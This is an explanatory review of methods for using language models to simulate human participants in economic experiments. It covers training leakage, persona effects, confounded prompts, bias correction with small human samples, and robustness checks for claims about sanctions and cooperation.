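- They translated the original into ten languages.
- They had GPT-4 write ten alternative versions with a different product, place or event, such as a bakery that raises the price of bread before a holiday.
- They had GPT-4 write ten "adversarial" versions, meant to make people answer differently.

In the alternative and adversarial versions, more right-wing personas still generally rated the increases as fairer. But in the translations, liberal personas rated them as fairer than moderates did, and conservatives rated them about the same as moderates. Horton and colleagues suggest that "liberal" and "conservative" mean different things in other languages.

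These results make it unlikely that GPT-4 was repeating a memorized answer to one famous question. It could still have been repeating what people write about socialists and libertarians, and changing the product in the question wouldn't rule that out. GPT-4 also wrote the stories that it then answered, so the adversarial versions may not have been very adversarial. A larger problem is that the 1986 paper gives little information about its respondents, and none that would show whether left-wing and right-wing Canadians answered the shovel question differently. The study therefore shows that the pattern in GPT-4's answers is fairly stable, but it can't show that people have the same pattern.

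*Large Language Models* (Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan, 2024) sets a stricter standard, "no training leakage". A test of a model's predictions is valid only if the test material was not in the model's training data. The authors advise against using GPT and Claude models for such tests because their developers don't disclose the training data. Telling a model to ignore everything after a certain date doesn't reliably prevent leakage.

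Few simulations come near this standard. Hullman and colleagues cite a review of 53 studies comparing models with people, only one of which tested the model on new scenarios against human forecasts. They also describe a way around the problem, which Benjamin Manning and Horton have used. The researcher defines a complete set of games, for example by combining different numbers of players and endowments, then tests a random sample of them on people. The model's accuracy in the sample is a fair estimate of its accuracy in the whole set, even if it has memorised a few of the games. The estimate may not hold for games outside the set.

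### Assistants that favour fair answers

The argument as stated leaves out post-training, which happens after a model learns from human text and before it answers a researcher. The near-even splits that most models choose by default could come from post-training rather than from human behaviour.

Horton and colleagues consider post-training an advantage because it teaches the model to follow instructions and so to stay in character. This is a good defence of motive personas but a weaker one of descriptive personas. Descriptive personas don't specify a motive, so the model may fall back on the assistant's tendency to share. The researcher would then mistake that tendency for a fact about accountants or secretaries.

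### What a persona selects and what it adds

A descriptive persona is supposed to make the model draw on what it has learned about a group, but that may be the group's reputation. Hullman and colleagues cite an experiment by Wang and others, who asked models to answer as members of various groups. The answers were often closer to what outsiders expected the group to say than to what its members said. Hullman and colleagues also cite a study in which models were less consistent when a persona combined views that seldom go together, as with a conservative who favours immigration.

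Horton and colleagues largely accept this. They write that a model asked to respond as a 30-year-old man must know how age and sex affect the decision, and that it may fall back on caricature. They prefer personas that state a motive from economic theory. Manning and Horton found that such personas brought the model's choices closer to those of Charness and Rabin's participants, while personas describing hobbies and favourite television programmes did little to improve the match.

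But using a motive persona as evidence about people can be criticized as circular. If a researcher tells an agent that it cares only about its own payoff and the agent keeps the money, she has learned that it can follow the instruction, but not that people are selfish. Calibrated mixtures have the same problem, because their information about how selfish people are comes from the human data. Horton and colleagues don't claim that a well-fitting mixture reveals people's real types.

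Economists have long complained that computer simulations only return what the researcher put in, because the researcher writes the agents' rules. Horton and colleagues reply that nobody programs *Homo silicus* directly, so it can produce results that its user didn't put there. This is true only when the persona leaves something open, and a selfish persona in a two-option dictator game does not. In one of the two-stage games, the first player can take a guaranteed 500 or let the second player choose between giving her 800 and giving her nothing. Selfishness alone doesn't determine what she does, because her best choice depends on what she expects from the second player. The agent's choice here therefore comes partly from the model, and the researcher can compare it with what people did.

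Another of their experiments leaves even more questions unanswered. It follows a study by Ryan Oprea, who asked people to value sets of 100 boxes, some containing money. In one version, people received the contents of one box drawn at random. They tended to overvalue small chances of a gain and undervalue large ones, a well-known pattern that psychologists usually explain by attitudes to risk. In the other version, people received the average amount across all the boxes, so there was no risk, but the pattern still appeared. Oprea argues that this happens because people find the valuation hard and fall back on rough rules.

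Horton and colleagues gave five models the same task with personas such as "you are very bad at math" and "you are a mathematical genius". In the more capable models, the pattern was clearest in agents told they were bad at maths, both with and without risk. The persona didn't mention small probabilities, so the prompt didn't simply dictate this result. Critics of Oprea think that people mistook the riskless version for a lottery, and Horton and colleagues say that only human data can decide between that explanation and Oprea's.

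### When changing one fact changes others

Gui and Toubia (2023), in *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior*, found that when the treatment in a prompt changes, the model may also change what it assumes about details the prompt leaves out, such as the simulated person's past or surroundings. In an experiment with people, random assignment ensures that the groups differ, on average, only in the treatment. The problem with simulated people would remain even if the model had learned everything correctly.

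They tested this with 40 supermarket products, each at eleven prices from zero to twice the normal price. They first asked GPT-4o mini to fill in details that the prompt had left out. When the current price was higher, the model also gave higher prices for the customer's last purchase and for a competing product. These guesses are reasonable, because such prices rise together in real shops. But they spoil the experiment, because a customer who thinks everything has become more expensive has less reason to refuse a high price.

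Next they asked whether the customer would buy. When about 1,000 Americans answered the same kind of question, fewer said yes as the price rose. The model's simulated customers bought most often at middling prices and less often at low ones.

Adding missing details about the customer to the prompt helped only up to a point. As the researchers went from 14 facts to 30, the model's error first fell and then rose. When they specified a competitor's price for Coca-Cola, simulated customers bought if Coca-Cola cost no more than the competitor and refused if it cost more. Real shoppers often don't check other prices, so mentioning the competitor's price made it matter more than it does in a shop.

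Gui and Toubia recommend telling the model about the experiment. Their original prompt could mean either what customers do when the price happens to be $5 or what they would do if an experimenter set it at $5. These questions have different answers, so no model can get both right from one prompt. The new prompt explained that the price was drawn at random and that the customer didn't know this. It reduced the error in every model they tried, by between 1 and more than 60 percent. In GPT-4o mini, the average error in the probability of buying fell from 0.53 to 0.40, which is still large. The new prompt also changed the model's role from a customer to an expert who predicts customers, which may account for some of the improvement.

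Horton and colleagues answer that people fill in missing facts too. In their hiring simulation, an employer chose between two dishwashers, one more experienced than the other. A $15 minimum wage raised the hourly pay of the person hired by $1.98 when the prompt gave a typical wage of $12, and by $1.31 when it gave no typical wage. In the second case, the model may have inferred the typical wage from what the applicants asked for, as a human manager might well do. Horton and colleagues treat this as the familiar question of whether an experiment's results carry over to other settings.

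The reply is only partly convincing. If human managers guess, their guesses are part of the behaviour the researcher wants to measure. A model's guesses are useful only if they resemble people's, and in the price experiment they led to purchases that looked nothing like people's. Random assignment also leaves a real manager's experience the same whichever wage she sees, whereas the wage in the prompt can change a simulated manager's experience.

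### Simulation as theory

Horton and colleagues avoid many of these objections by claiming less for simulations, which they compare to economic theory. An economist with a toy model works out what would follow from certain assumptions and then looks for evidence. A simulation can be used the same way, and it is more flexible. For example, a prompt can mention a third player or a friendship in one sentence, while Charness and Rabin's utility function covers only two players and has no term for friendship.

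Horton and colleagues give the example of why large firms pay more than small ones for similar workers. A researcher might have an agent choose between offers from a start-up and a large company. If the agent keeps bringing up the risk of layoffs, she has a possible mechanism to look for in real employment data, and she doesn't need to believe the agent to do so. They add that experts are poor at predicting experimental results, so a simulation could be useful without being very accurate.

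A simulation used only as a source of ideas still has to be better than chance. Hullman and colleagues cite a project by Cui and others that repeated 156 published experiments with language models. Depending on the model, the simulations reproduced up to 81 percent of the main effects, but they also produced significant effects in up to 83 percent of the cases where people had shown none. If a researcher used a simulation with these rates to screen 100 hypotheses, of which 10 were true, it would support about 8 of the true ones and about 75 of the 90 false ones. About 10 percent of the supported hypotheses would be true, which is no better than choosing from the original 100 at random.

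This calculation is pessimistic because it uses the highest figure in each case, and because some effects that the human studies missed may be real. Even so, a researcher who counts every significant simulated effect as a lead will have a great many leads. Ranking hypotheses by the size of the simulated effect might work better than sorting them into supported and unsupported.

Horton and his two coauthors have a financial stake in this kind of research. Horton is an economic adviser to Anthropic, which develops Claude, and all three declare a financial interest in Expected Parrot, whose website hosts their simulations and the guide to their software. Gui and Toubia list Expected Parrot among the firms that use language models to provide customer insights. Horton and his coauthors disclose their interests on the first page and have published their code, so others can check the results. Their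 broader argument that simulation is useful is harder to check with the code, so their interests are worth keeping in mind when judging it.

### Simulation as data

Other researchers want to replace respondents with simulated answers. They typically show that a model matches people in one experiment, then use the model without human respondents in a related one. Ludwig and colleagues point out that this assumes the model makes no errors that matter in the new experiment, which nobody can know without asking people.

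A model can be accurate on average and still produce misleading estimates. Suppose it predicts every person's contribution to a public good one token too high when the group can punish and one token too low when it can't. If the two conditions are the same size, the average error is zero. The estimated effect of punishment is still two tokens too large, and adding simulated players won't reduce that error. Hullman and colleagues cite a demonstration by Egami and others in which a model labelled 90 percent of cases correctly, but an estimate calculated from those labels was off by about 30 percent, and its 95 percent confidence intervals contained the true value only about 40 percent of the time.

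The choice of prompt can also change the result. Ludwig and colleagues had several GPT models label financial headlines as good or bad news, using nine prompts for each model, and then related the labels to share prices. Some combinations of model and prompt gave results with opposite signs. A researcher could therefore try prompts until she found the answer she wanted. Horton and colleagues call this "prompt hacking" and recommend reporting many versions of the prompt and publishing the code. That would reveal when a result depends on the prompt, but it wouldn't show which version agrees with people.

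### Correcting a simulation with a small human sample

Ludwig and colleagues propose collecting some human answers and using them to measure the model's error. Suppose 200 people play a public goods game and contribute an average of 11.0 of their 20 tokens. A model given a description of each person predicts an average of 14.0 for these 200 people and 14.4 for another 10,000 from the same population who haven't played. The simulation alone would give an estimate of 14.4 with a tiny margin of error, but it would be badly wrong. The model overestimated the average for the 200 people by 3.0 tokens, so the corrected estimate is 14.4 − 3.0 = 11.4.

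Prediction-powered inference, a method that Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, is a more general form of this correction. Let H be the human average, P₁ the model's average prediction for the same people, and P₂ its average prediction for the others. The estimate is:

H − λ · (P₁ − P₂)

The weight λ sets how much the simulated answers count. At λ = 1, the estimate is 11.0 − (14.0 − 14.4) = 11.4, as before. At λ = 0, the simulated answers are ignored and the estimate is 11.0. The model's overestimate appears in both P₁ and P₂, so subtracting one from the other cancels it out. The difference is evidence of whether the 200 players happen to be more or less generous than the population. The researcher chooses λ to make the estimate as precise as possible.

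The gain in precision depends on how well the model predicts which people contribute more. If r is the correlation between its predictions and people's choices, then n people and an unlimited number of simulated answers are worth about n/(1 − r²) people when estimating an average. For 1,000 people, that means:

| Correlation | Where it comes from | Equivalent number of people |
|---|---|---|
| 0.11 | Park and colleagues' interview agents in five games | 1,012 |
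| 0.44 | The same people's own choices in another session | 1,240 |
| 0.90 | Hypothetical | 5,263 |

With the interview agents, an unlimited number of simulated players would add as much precision as 12 extra people. If the agents' predictions varied as much as people's choices do, the full correction (λ = 1) would give a less precise estimate than the 1,000 people alone.

Published gains from combining simulated answers with human ones are also modest. Hullman and colleagues report that David Broska, one of the paper's authors, and others combined 10,000 human decisions in moral dilemmas with 100,000 simulated ones. The combined data were at most as informative as 11,275 human decisions. In *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data* (2025), Krsteski and colleagues combined simulated survey answers with 100 human ones to correct for bias. This reduced the bias, and Hullman and colleagues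 put the gain in effective sample size at up to 14 percent.

Ludwig and colleagues got better results when they had GPT models sort bills in the US Congress by topic. They drew 5,000 bills at a time and used human labels for only 250. The corrected estimates were close to unbiased and more precise than estimates from the 250 labeled bills alone. But a careful reader can usually tell what a bill is about, whereas nobody can reliably tell from a description how much a person will give to a stranger.

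The method also requires that the human and simulated samples represent the same population and that the model has not trained on the human answers. The human sample must cover the situation under study, so data from people who played without punishment can't correct a simulation of play with punishment. In a study with many questions, the researcher must decide how many human answers to collect for each. *Rectification Difficulty and Optimal Sample Allocation in LLM-Augmented Surveys* (2026) proposes a way to divide a fixed budget among the questions before collecting any human answers.

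### How much checking a claim needs

In *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, Ye and colleagues argue that stronger claims need stronger checks. They distinguish exploratory, mechanism and policy claims. Here is the scale applied to the claim that sanctions raise cooperation:

| Type | Example | Checks |
|---|---|---|
| Exploratory | Sanctions may raise contributions, so it is worth testing this on people | The result doesn't depend on a single prompt, random seed or model |
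| Mechanism | Sanctions raise contributions because members fear losing tokens | The result also survives changes to the agents' descriptions, their memory, the order of play, the environment and the measure of cooperation |
| Policy | This irrigation cooperative should fine members who take too much water | The most demanding version of all these checks |

Open-ended simulations and those with high stakes need more checking than simple games. No study can vary everything, so Ye and colleagues recommend starting with the features most likely to produce the result by accident. They also separate changes that matter to the claim from changes that shouldn't. If sanctions work only when they are severe, the claim holds within limits, but if they work only when the persona is written as a paragraph, the result is an artefact. Their own 76-point difference between a paragraph and a list came from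 a change that shouldn't matter. Passing every check shows that a result is stable, but they add that a claim about people also needs evidence from people.

#### Sanctions as a lead

Testing the exploratory claim requires several prompt wordings and at least two models from different developers. To isolate the effect of sanctions, a researcher would also have to assign agents to groups at random. In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, agents chose whether to join the group with sanctions, so high contributions there could mean that cooperative agents preferred that group.

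Even a clean result would add little if it only reproduced what people did in Fehr and Gächter's experiments, since the models were probably trained on descriptions of them. Simulating a less familiar case, such as sanctions that reach the free-rider three rounds late, would be more useful.

#### Sanctions as an explanation

To test whether fear of losing tokens explains the effect, the researcher could add a version in which members can "punish" one another but the punishment takes nothing away. If contributions rise just as much, the agents are probably responding to the word "punish". She could also replace "punish" with "reduce another member's tokens". These versions test the explanation directly, so she should run them before considering the format of the record of play.

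Gui and Toubia's problem could easily arise here. Real groups often introduce fines because members have been free-riding, and a model might assume that history whenever the prompt mentions sanctions. The researcher could check by asking the model in separate queries how the group behaved in the past, with and without sanctions available, and comparing the answers. She could also tell the model that a coin toss decided which groups received sanctions. Neither step guarantees that agents and people respond for the same reason.

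#### Sanctions as advice

The irrigation cooperative needs to know what its own members would do. Suppose fines seem worthwhile only if they raise contributions by at least 3 tokens. The simulation shows a rise of 6, but a small trial with members shows a rise of 2, so the simulation overstates the effect by about 4. *Using Large Language Models as Low-Cost Statistical Estimators for Human-Response Data* (2026) gives the rule that a model is unsuitable, however many answers it supplies, if its estimated bias is at least as large as the effect of interest. The estimated bias of about 4 tokens is larger than the 3-token effect that matters here, so the cooperative should extend the trial with its members instead of running more simulations.

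A simulation of punishment should measure what group members earn as well as how often they cooperate, because punishment can reduce a group's earnings by more than the added cooperation raises them, as it did for o3-mini's agents at high reasoning effort. The cooperation rate alone would make such punishment look successful.
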